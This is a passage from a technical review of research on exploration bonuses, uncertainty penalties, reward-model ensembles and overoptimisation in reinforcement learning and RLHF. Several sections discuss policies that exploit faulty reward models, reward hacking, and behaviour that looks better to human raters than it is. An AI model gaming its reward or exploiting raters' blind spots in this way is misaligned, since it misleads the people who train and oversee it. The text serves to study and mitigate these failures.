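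The researchers added this to an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, and tested both versions in a small maze. With no noise, both explored the whole maze. When moving blocks followed random paths, the original got little further than halfway. When doing nothing produced a layer of static, the original did nothing endlessly. Agents trained with random network distillation coped with the blocks but also did badly with the static. The hindsight version explored about as well with either kind of noise as it had without any.

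The improvement also appeared in a harder game, a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. With only the curiosity bonus as reward, the original method made almost no progress, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms.

These results come from three training runs per setting, and a comparison on ten Atari games used only one. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus falls to zero once the networks are fully trained, but the proof assumes that the networks can represent how the world works (realizability). If they cannot, some of the bonus may remain.

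### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version for large neural networks called learning progress monitoring. Its bonus is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

With each update to the forward model, a second network learns to estimate the size of the previous version's errors. For a screen of static, the log error falls by about 0.29 between the first frame and the second, but only by about 0.0001 between the 100th and the 101st. The error remains large, but the bonus almost disappears because the error has nearly stopped falling.

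In the test with handwritten digits, the bonus fell to zero after about 150 training steps for both predictable and random transitions. The aleatoric mapping agent's bonuses took about 400 steps to reach zero, and differed between the two kinds of transition until then. Speed matters because an agent can waste a lot of time on noise before the bonus for noise fades.

Hou and colleagues then tested several methods on a version of MountainCar, a task in which the agent controls a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could also freeze the car and see random numbers. The table shows the share of the environment that each method explored, averaged over five runs.

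| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but ensemble disagreement explored considerably more without noise. With noise, the two differed by only six percentage points, while the results for learning progress had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against plain prediction error, but does not clearly show which of the two best methods is better.

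In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents rewarded for learning progress visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, agents rewarded for distance from remembered states did slightly better.

Hou and colleagues also prove that, if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the bonus is zero only when the model has learned nothing from the new data. The bonus can be zero even when there is more to learn. If a model is temporarily stuck on a difficult but predictable task, its errors stop falling and the bonus no longer rewards the agent for continuing.

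Most of these remedies try to stop rewarding noise, but *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a bonus that can also penalize it. The bonus rewards epistemic uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. The penalty disappears if the agent's likely next steps lead to places with enough epistemic uncertainty, so the agent can still cross a noisy area to reach something it can learn about.

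### Are people drawn to randomness too?

Hou and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. A later experiment suggests that people can be drawn to randomness even when it offers no reward. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 63 volunteers to find their way through 61 linked images, and analysed the results of 57 of the volunteers. Each image offered three actions. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times.

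One action led to a region of 50 images that contained no rewards. There, two of the three actions led to another random image in the region, and the third led back out. The researchers also arranged the links so that everyone would almost certainly find the same goal each time, but varied its value. Participants who found the 2-franc goal had a reason to keep looking for a better one, while those who found the 4-franc goal had no financial reason to explore further.

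The 2-franc group spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds. Some of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region. Poor knowledge of the layout is unlikely to explain this, because when participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75% correctly drew each link on the route to the last image before the goal.

The researchers compared computer models of this behaviour. The model that fit best seeks novelty, meaning states it has seen less often. It outperformed models that seek surprise or information, and one with no curiosity bonus. A model that seeks information eventually stops favouring the random region, because it has nothing more to learn there. By the last round, the novelty model correctly predicted over 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% for random guessing.

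The experiment does not show that people would watch grey static for hours, because each of the 50 images was different and visiting the region was more like changing channels. Exploring also required nothing from participants except time and effort. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media, but they did not test that comparison. They also caution that their model, which has about 30 parameters, summarises what people did and may not describe how they made their choices.

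### When human raters supply the randomness

A person's choice between two answers can be as unpredictable as a pixel of static. If people are evenly split, recording each choice as 0 or 1 gives a variance of 0.25, the same as for the pixel. If 60% prefer one answer, the variance is still 0.24. An agent that receives a bonus for failing to predict the next rater's choice could therefore keep returning to questions that divide people, even after it has learned what share of them choose each answer.

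The same problem can affect a system that decides which comparisons to send to human raters. Suppose all the models in an ensemble predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer answer A in one pair, while for another pair half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a system that uses only the average will treat the pairs as equally uncertain. But a label for the second pair would show which models are more likely to be right, while a label for the first would add little information because the models already agree.

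A standard measure separates the two cases:

information from a label = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second. *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to label, treats the subtracted term as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and uses it to filter out ambiguous comparisons. But if the models all predict 50% because they share a blind spot, the filter will discard a comparison that people might have found easy.

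*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) does not show that it is worth collecting more labels on questions that divide people, although it seems to. The paper studied models that score individual reasoning steps, and found that ensemble disagreement and a measure it calls aleatoric uncertainty complemented each other in choosing what to label. But the second measure is based on the entropy of a model's prediction, which is also high when the model has not learned the answer.

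Asking several people about the same case is a more direct way to detect disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* estimates rater disagreement from several ratings of each action and keeps it separate from disagreement between models. Repeated ratings leave fewer labels for cases nobody has judged.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly human disagreement attracts a learning agent. *AERO* justifies its filter by citing earlier work on uncertainty in noisy data, and the experiments with televisions used artificial noise. Human disagreement may be less of a problem than static, since an agent can predict some of it from who is answering. To measure the effect, researchers would need to collect several human labels for each comparison and check whether the agent keeps requesting labels for pairs even when it can already predict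 how people's answers will split.

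## Exploration bonuses on reward models trained from human preferences

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for uncertainty about what it will see next. The same device works for uncertainty about what people want, if the agent gets a bonus for behaviour that its reward model cannot yet score with confidence. The hope is that people will then judge this behaviour, and that their judgements will correct the reward model. Training repeats five steps:

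1. Fit an ensemble of reward models to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Score each action or response by the models' average, plus a bonus for their disagreement.
3. Train the policy to earn a high total.
4. Show people pairs of behaviours from the new policy and record which they prefer.
5. Add these comparisons to the data and fit the reward models again.

Suppose the models give a familiar response an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an odd response an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the odd response is really worth 0. A bonus of one standard deviation raises the scores to 1.1 and 1.3, so the policy moves towards the odd response.

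Accurate comparisons might lower the odd response's average to 0.1 and its standard deviation to 0.2, for a total of 0.3, and the policy would stop producing it. If nobody judges the response, its total stays at 1.3 and the policy keeps producing it. If people judge it but mistakenly prefer it, its average might rise to 1.5 while its standard deviation falls to 0.2, for a total of 1.7. In that case the bonus has shrunk, as it should after learning, but the error has grown and the models now share it.

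*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* treats disagreement as evidence that the reward is untrustworthy, rather than as a reason to raise the score. Hahami and colleagues give a formula that yields either a bonus or a penalty, depending on a sign.

### RUNE

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple version of this loop called RUNE. They trained three reward networks on the same comparisons from different random starting points, and rewarded the agent at each step with

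mean of the three scores + β · (standard deviation of the three scores).

Each network's score lies between −1 and 1, and β starts at 0.05 and decays during training, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06 per step. It therefore matters mostly when the average scores are close. After every refit, the program recalculates the scores and bonuses for all stored experience, so a correction also changes what the agent learns from its earlier visits.

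The agents controlled a simulated robot arm in tasks such as opening a drawer. The teacher was a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Liang and colleagues added RUNE to two existing methods, PrefPPO for the button task and PEBBLE for the others. The table shows success rates at the smaller of the two label budgets they tried for each task, with standard deviations over five runs.

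| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 5,000 | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Door open | 2,000 | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door close | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Window close | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 35% ± 31 | 51% ± 27 |

Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give 80% ± 40, so the whole improvement on "door close" could come from a single run. The consistency across tasks is better evidence, since RUNE had the higher average in 12 of 14 comparisons over both budgets and tied in the other two. It also learned faster than agents with bonuses for visiting new states or for failing to predict the next state.

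On the door-opening task, RUNE learned a reward closer to the true reward than the one learned without the bonus. But Liang and colleagues measured this on states that a randomly acting robot visits. A trained robot visits different states, and the learned reward could be much less accurate there.

### Why a language model may never try the best answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they already explore a little. Relying on this randomness is called passive exploration, and it can fail when the best answer is rare. Suppose one response scores a point higher than all the others, but the reference model produces it only once in 10,000 attempts. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would give this response 69% of the time. But if the reference model writes sixteen responses, the chance that this response is among them is only 0.16%, so people will rarely have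 the opportunity to choose it.

The problem grows quickly as the penalty gets weaker. At β = 0.05, the best policy would give the response 69% of the time even if the reference model produced it only once in 220 million attempts. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites an earlier proof that passive exploration can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. A real model may do better, since comparisons on other prompts can gradually make a rare kind of answer more common.

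Measuring uncertainty directly is expensive for large language models. Several researchers have therefore tried to build optimism into the fitting of the reward model. The theory behind two of their methods, SELM and VPO, has the reward model minimise

(error in predicting people's choices) − κ · max over π of {E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)}.

The second term, weighted by κ, favours reward models under which some policy could score very highly. Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, it should favour the one whose best policy scores highest.

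### A bonus that cancels out

Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, this bonus does not change the set of optimal policies.

Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt raises the maximum in the second term by five. But only differences between scores affect the predicted choices and the best policy, so both stay the same. The reward model's scores can therefore be as high as the bonus requires without making any unfamiliar response more attractive than a familiar one.

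Li and colleagues show that, with some other measures of distance between policies, the bonus works against exploration by pulling the policy towards responses the reference model already produces often.

SELM and VPO could still work in practice, because their implementations use approximations that the proof does not cover. SELM and a third method, XPO, lower the policy's probability of giving responses drawn from the reference model. Since probabilities must sum to one, this leaves more probability for other responses.

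The General Exploratory Bonus makes this the starting point. It adds a term that depends on the reference model and offsets the pull towards it. In one version, the bonus is simply

−π(y|x), averaged over responses y drawn from the reference model.

If the reference model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%, the bonus pushes the first one's probability down nine times as hard as the second's. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it does not make the preferred ones less likely. They also show that the working versions of SELM, XPO and VPO are special cases.

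This bonus rewards rarity, which is only a rough guide to uncertainty. A response may be rare because it is gibberish, and a reward model may already predict a low reward for gibberish with little uncertainty. RUNE's bonus would be small in that case because its networks would predict similar rewards.

Li and colleagues trained two language models for three rounds, using preferences from another reward model. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward network. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

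| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General Exploratory Bonus (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The exact form of the old bonus scored the same as no bonus on both models, as the proof implies. The new bonus gained one to three percentage points, but the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The answers also did not become much more varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% without the bonus and 26.9% to 27.4% with it.

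The bonus produced larger gains on a harder test. Li and colleagues removed mathematics problems that a language model could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 that it rarely solved. After training on these without the bonus, the model solved 56.9% of test problems at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 61.9% to 62.8% after training with it. A program checked the answers during training, so the labels did not depend on a proxy's scores for unfamiliar responses. The experiment supports exploration when correct feedback is available, but it doesn't show what the bonus does when a rare answer only looks right.

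### Exploring without a bonus

Bonuses may be less necessary in language-model training than in an ordinary bandit problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that regret grows only logarithmically when the policy follows its current reward estimates. This bound matches the best earlier ones for optimistic methods, and greedy sampling performed about as well as those methods in experiments.

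It works because the KL penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, every response keeps at least 37% of its probability under the reference model, however badly the reward model underrates it. At β = 0.1, that minimum falls to about one part in 22,000. A logarithmic bound therefore doesn't rule out very slow learning in the early rounds when the penalty is weak.

Wu and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for an uncertainty bonus, but they note that calculating the bonus can require solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round. Their 2026 paper, which covers f-divergences (a family of distance measures that includes KL), offers an alternative that needs no uncertainty estimate. It samples the responses whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, this method did better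 than the bonus, and greedy sampling was competitive. The simulated rewards were a weighted sum of 25 features, which is much easier to learn than human preferences.

Another approach is to direct comparisons towards the differences in reward that matter for improving the policy, as Li and Yan (2025) do in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), faster than logarithmically, but does not depend exponentially on any feature of the problem. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keeps a bonus but calculates it from past comparisons. Zhang argues that the usual bonuses are hard to estimate from limited data, so the policy may stop exploring a promising region too early.

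Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty to choose which two responses the rater compares, but train the policy on the estimated reward without a bonus for disagreement. An uncertain response can therefore be chosen for comparison without earning the policy extra reward. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what ordinary training achieved with 200,000. Extrapolating far beyond the range they tested, they expect a million labels to match what ordinary training would achieve with a billion.

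### Planning with several uncertainties

A robot may be unsure both how the world will respond to its actions and which outcomes people prefer. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, designed an agent that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty when it plans. It simulates many action sequences and scores each by its expected reward, plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's next states and the value of whatever comes after the sequence. When choosing clips for people to compare, it also favours those that seem good and have uncertain rewards.

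The agent plans with an uncertainty bonus only while it can still ask for comparisons. When the comparison budget runs out, it switches to a learned policy without the bonus, because nobody will judge the results and uncertain actions no longer have extra value.

On ten simulated robot tasks, the full method's success rate averaged 76.1% over training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. Nabail and colleagues then removed one component at a time.

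| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertain later value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain next states | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of comparisons | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

The bonus for uncertainty about people's preferences added only 0.6 percentage points. Removing it lowered success from 77.7% to 68.3% on the drawer-opening task but raised it from 70.7% to 84.5% on the door-opening task. With as few as five runs per version, differences this inconsistent are weak evidence either way. Exploration clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from learning how the robot moves and from choosing better comparisons. The labels were again free of errors.

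### When labels arrive late

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well new labels repair a reward model that a policy has learned to exploit. A large reward model stood in for the human raters, and much smaller ones learned from its choices. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and trained the policy against it.

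The gap between the small model's and the large model's scores tended to narrow from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

Policies that restarted each round from the original language model were reliable, but those that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early mistakes learned from a faulty reward model, even after it was corrected.

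Asghari and colleagues also found that replacing a single round of labelling with periodic rounds improved performance, and that the improvement grew as the interval between rounds shrank. But even with frequent labels, earlier methods that updated continuously tended to collapse after a certain number of batches, until Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to each training signal.

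Both studies support the idea that fresh labels correct a policy's mistakes. But neither rewarded the policy for uncertainty, so they do not measure what happens when a bonus leads the policy to those mistakes. Both also used the simulated rater to evaluate the final policy, so any behavior the rater wrongly favored would have counted as success.

### When labels are wrong

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test of a bonus with unreliable labels. They trained simulated robots with a scripted teacher that gave wrong answers at random, at five error rates up to 30%. RUNE is PEBBLE with a bonus, so comparing the two shows the bonus's effect. The table gives averages and standard deviations across all five error rates, with ten runs at each.

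| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 692 ± 193 | 584 ± 272 |
| Cheetah (score) | 605 ± 127 | 424 ± 205 |
| Quadruped (score) | 209 ± 107 | 153 ± 131 |
| Button press (success) | 50% ± 30 | 27% ± 19 |
| Sweep into (success) | 19% ± 30 | 15% ± 19 |
| Hammer (success) | 26% ± 32 | 12% ± 19 |

The average was lower with the bonus on all six tasks, whereas the bonus had never lowered the average in Liang and colleagues' experiments with a perfect teacher. The spreads are wide, partly because they combine mild and severe error rates. Two other methods designed to learn from fewer labels also did worse than PEBBLE on every task, though neither uses RUNE's bonus. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing efficiency makes methods rely too heavily on the quality of feedback, so the weakness may not be specific to optimism.

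Random errors mainly make learning slower. Suppose an agent uses a rater's comparisons to learn whether an unfamiliar response is one point better or one point worse than a familiar one. If 30% of the answers are flipped at random, the agent needs about seven times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence, even if it knows the error rate. At 40%, it needs about 27 times as many. During that time, the response's reward stays uncertain and the bonus keeps drawing the policy toward it.

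Real error rates are hard to establish. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and found that nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's reward formula. They did not test RUNE with these labels. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), a later study of drone acrobatics, found that one annotator disagreed 39% of the time, excluding ties, with a reward that the same annotator had written by hand. Some of the students' apparent errors may therefore have been faults in the formula.

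Merk and colleagues also tested a bonus like RUNE's, using 1,000 labels generated by a script. On a simulated walking task, the bonus raised the average score from 778 to 829. On a looping manoeuvre with a simulated drone, it lowered the score from 281 to 154. The score rose to 382 when they also reset the least accurate reward network before each refit. One badly fitted network is enough to create disagreement, and therefore a bonus, where the others are already right. But each result averages only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 187 on the drone task. They also did not test resetting without the bonus.

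The next table sets out which parts of the worry each experiment addresses.

| Study | Exploration bonus in training | Timing or number of labels varied | Label errors varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Number | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, for rare responses | No | No |
| Nabail and colleagues | Yes | Number, on two tasks | No |
| Merk and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Asghari and colleagues | No, only in choosing comparisons | Both | No |
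| Wolf and colleagues | No | Rounds of new labels | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Not separately for RUNE | Yes, at random |

None of these experiments tests how delaying the labels, with everything else held fixed, affects training with and without a bonus. None includes a rater who can be fooled by particular behaviour. Enough labels will eventually reveal the better option if errors are random and affect fewer than half the answers, but if a behaviour reliably looks better than it is, more labels make the reward models more confident in the wrong answer.

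The drone study shows how this could happen even with a careful annotator. Merk and colleagues also trained a policy on 1,000 comparisons from the human annotator, who watched rendered clips of the flights. The annotator could judge the shape of a loop, but could not see how much energy the drone used or how fast it was rotating about each axis. However many clips they watched, the annotator would not have marked down a smooth-looking flight for wasting energy.

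## Subtracting uncertainty from the estimated reward

An agent can also use its uncertainty to avoid unfamiliar options, by subtracting a margin from the estimated reward instead of adding one. This gives a lower confidence bound:

score = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Ranking options this way is a form of pessimism, because it uses a plausible low value of each option's reward.

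Whether it is better to add or subtract depends largely on whether the agent will get feedback. Suppose the agent knows that its estimate for each option is off by at most w, and that w varies between options. Compared with choosing the best option, the agent loses at most

- twice the w of the option it picks, if it ranks options by estimate + w
- twice the w of the best option, if it ranks them by estimate − w.

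The second bound follows from the agent's choice of the option with the highest lower bound. That option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most 2w below its true value.

The optimist's guarantee improves with feedback, because each trial reduces w for the option the agent picked. With a frozen reward model, w never shrinks, and optimism favours options with large w. The pessimist's guarantee needs no further feedback and is strong whenever the existing data cover the best option well, however large the errors are elsewhere.

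In the earlier example of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar options, the highest estimate was 1.64 among the familiar options and 2.80 among the unfamiliar ones. Subtracting two standard deviations of error reduces these to 1.44 and 0.80, so the agent picks the familiar option, as the Bayesian agent did. Any penalty above about 1.3 standard deviations has the same effect. Pessimism doesn't rule out every unfamiliar option. When the unfamiliar options varied more in true value, the highest estimate among them was 5.6, and the agent would still pick that option after the same penalty.

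Pessimism can reduce an agent's reward when feedback is available. In the +1/−1 example, an agent that values the unfamiliar option at −1 will never try it, so it misses the 3.4 it could have earned on average over ten rounds.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied pessimism to reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and the robot may drive straight into lava after deployment.

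The researchers' solution is to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and to interpret it in light of the maps she had in mind. They assume that

P(Alice writes this reward function | her true goals) ∝ exp(c · V),

where V is how well the resulting behaviour serves her true goals on the test maps, and c is how good she is at designing rewards. On maps without lava, V is the same whether she hates lava or loves it. Bayes's rule therefore tells the robot something about dirt and grass but leaves it as uncertain about lava as before.

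That uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing the lava, and the detour has a reward of −4. Crossing has an expected reward of 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over several possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average. They instead sampled reward functions from the robot's beliefs and had it choose the route with the best worst case. In this example, the worst case is −10 for crossing and −4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

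In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered the lava less often than robots that optimized the reward function as written. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector, only a list of 50 numbers describing each square. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as the target.

Worst-case planning is sensitive to the choice of zero. Suppose that actions A and B are worth 5 and 3 under one possible reward function, and 1 and 2 under another. The worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the agent picks B. If the agent instead measures everything relative to A, then A is always worth 0 and B is worth −2 or +1, so the agent picks A, although the differences between the actions haven't changed.

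The designer therefore has to choose a reference point, which determines what the agent does when it is very uncertain. If the reference is the starting position, the agent tends to stay there. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, typical behaviour on the training maps worked best as a reference. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible reward functions, and treats worst-case planning as one way to do this.

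### One formula for the bonus and the penalty

Hahami and colleagues ask what single number should replace an uncertain reward when training a language model with the usual KL penalty, with coefficient β. They reach two answers that differ only in sign.

The optimistic answer treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response with reward r is a success, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of success is the average, E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes's rule then gives a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by this average. With a known reward, the best policy multiplies it by exp(r/β). The known reward that would produce the same policy is therefore

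r₊ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

For the pessimistic answer, imagine an adversary who can replace the agent's beliefs p about the reward with a different distribution Q. The adversary wants the reward to be low but pays a price for moving away from p:

r₋ = the minimum over Q of {E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)}.

The adversary's best choice is to multiply p(r) by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing C for E[exp(−r/β)], the price is then −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term, which leaves

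r₋ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

By Jensen's inequality, r₊ is never below the expected reward and r₋ is never above it. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(tr)] = exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives

r₊ = μ + σ²/2β and r₋ = μ − σ²/2β.

An agent that maximises expected reward uses only μ, so it neither adds a bonus for uncertainty nor subtracts a penalty. The bonus comes from treating exp(r/β) as a probability of success, and the penalty comes from assuming an adversary.

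Developers often combine an ensemble's scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show how all three relate to r₋. It approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary's penalty becomes prohibitive, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The mean minus a multiple of the variance matches r₋ exactly when beliefs are normally distributed and approximates it otherwise.

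The five reward models in the earlier example scored a response −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5. These scores have a mean of 2 and an estimated variance of 6.5.

| β | r₊ | r₋ | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.84 | −0.84 | −30.5 |

Suppose the reference policy produces this disputed response as often as one that all five models scored close to 2. At β = 1, an agent using r₊ would produce the disputed response 5.7 times as often as the other, while an agent using r₋ would produce it 5.7 times less often.

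The last column shows where the variance penalty fails. At β = 1 it gives a value below the lowest of the five scores, and at β = 0.1 the value is absurdly low. The variance also doesn't show whether the outliers are high or low. Suppose eight of ten models score one response 3 and the other two score it −2, while eight score another response 1 and two score it 6. Both responses have the same mean and variance, so at β = 1 the variance penalty values both at −0.22. But the exact formula, r₋, gives −0.42 for the response with two low outliers and 1.22 for the one with two high outliers. It mostly discounts the high outliers, which is useful if a few faulty models are overrating the response.

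Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably. They also caution that the penalty is only as accurate as the uncertainty estimate. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the penalty should be four times as large. Using the same β for the policy and the adversary is also a simplification, since a designer could be stricter about one than the other. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether its default would train better models.

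### Penalising disagreement in an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had already tested the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three rules improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, though, quality under the mean eventually began to fall as the number of answers grew. This didn't happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

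The researchers then trained a language model against the ensembles. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

They also measured how much the reward models disagreed about the language model's answers. With clean labels, the variance of the reward models' scores nearly tripled during training on the mean score. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The mean contains no exploration bonus, so this is direct evidence that ordinary optimisation can draw a policy towards responses whose rewards are uncertain.

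Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more about the responses of a policy trained against one of them. When choosing the best of sixteen responses, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

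The table shows how often the chosen summaries beat those of the original model, as judged by a larger reward model. Both ensembles used the mean of five models.

| Reward used to choose summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining mattered more than the rule for combining scores. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarisation task. Much of the benefit of an ensemble may therefore come from averaging out independent errors, and the penalty may help more when the labels are noisy or the models are small.

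Eisenstein and colleagues also had to give the reward models in their ensemble a common zero point. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one model might score every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do. That model would always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would rank responses exactly as that model did. They prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that kept the two scores in each comparison centred near zero.

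### From curiosity to caution

Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble requires several reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure it with less computation by reversing a curiosity bonus. Their method resembles random network distillation, but it penalises prediction errors instead of rewarding them.

They start with a frozen reward model and take the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each response. They then train a smaller network to predict these numbers from the prompt and response, using ordinary answers from the language model as training data. The score of a new response is

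reward model's score − λ · ‖predicted numbers − actual numbers‖².

Unusual responses therefore tend to get larger penalties. No people need to label the answers used in training.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the score determined which one to submit. They trained the predictor only on answers to other GSM8K problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

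| Score used to pick the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

When the reward model alone chose the answer, adding more candidates eventually led to worse choices. On GSM8K, the uncertainty penalty prevented most of that decline, and accuracy with 512 candidates was almost ten percentage points higher than without the penalty.

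The combined score did less well on the other two tests. Accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on both tests the penalty worked best alone, without the reward model. The penalty alone picks whichever answer looks most like the language model's usual answers to grade-school maths problems. Its better results suggest that the reward model was unreliable on the harder problems, not that the penalised reward was accurate. Majority voting would also favour typical answers, but the paper doesn't test it.

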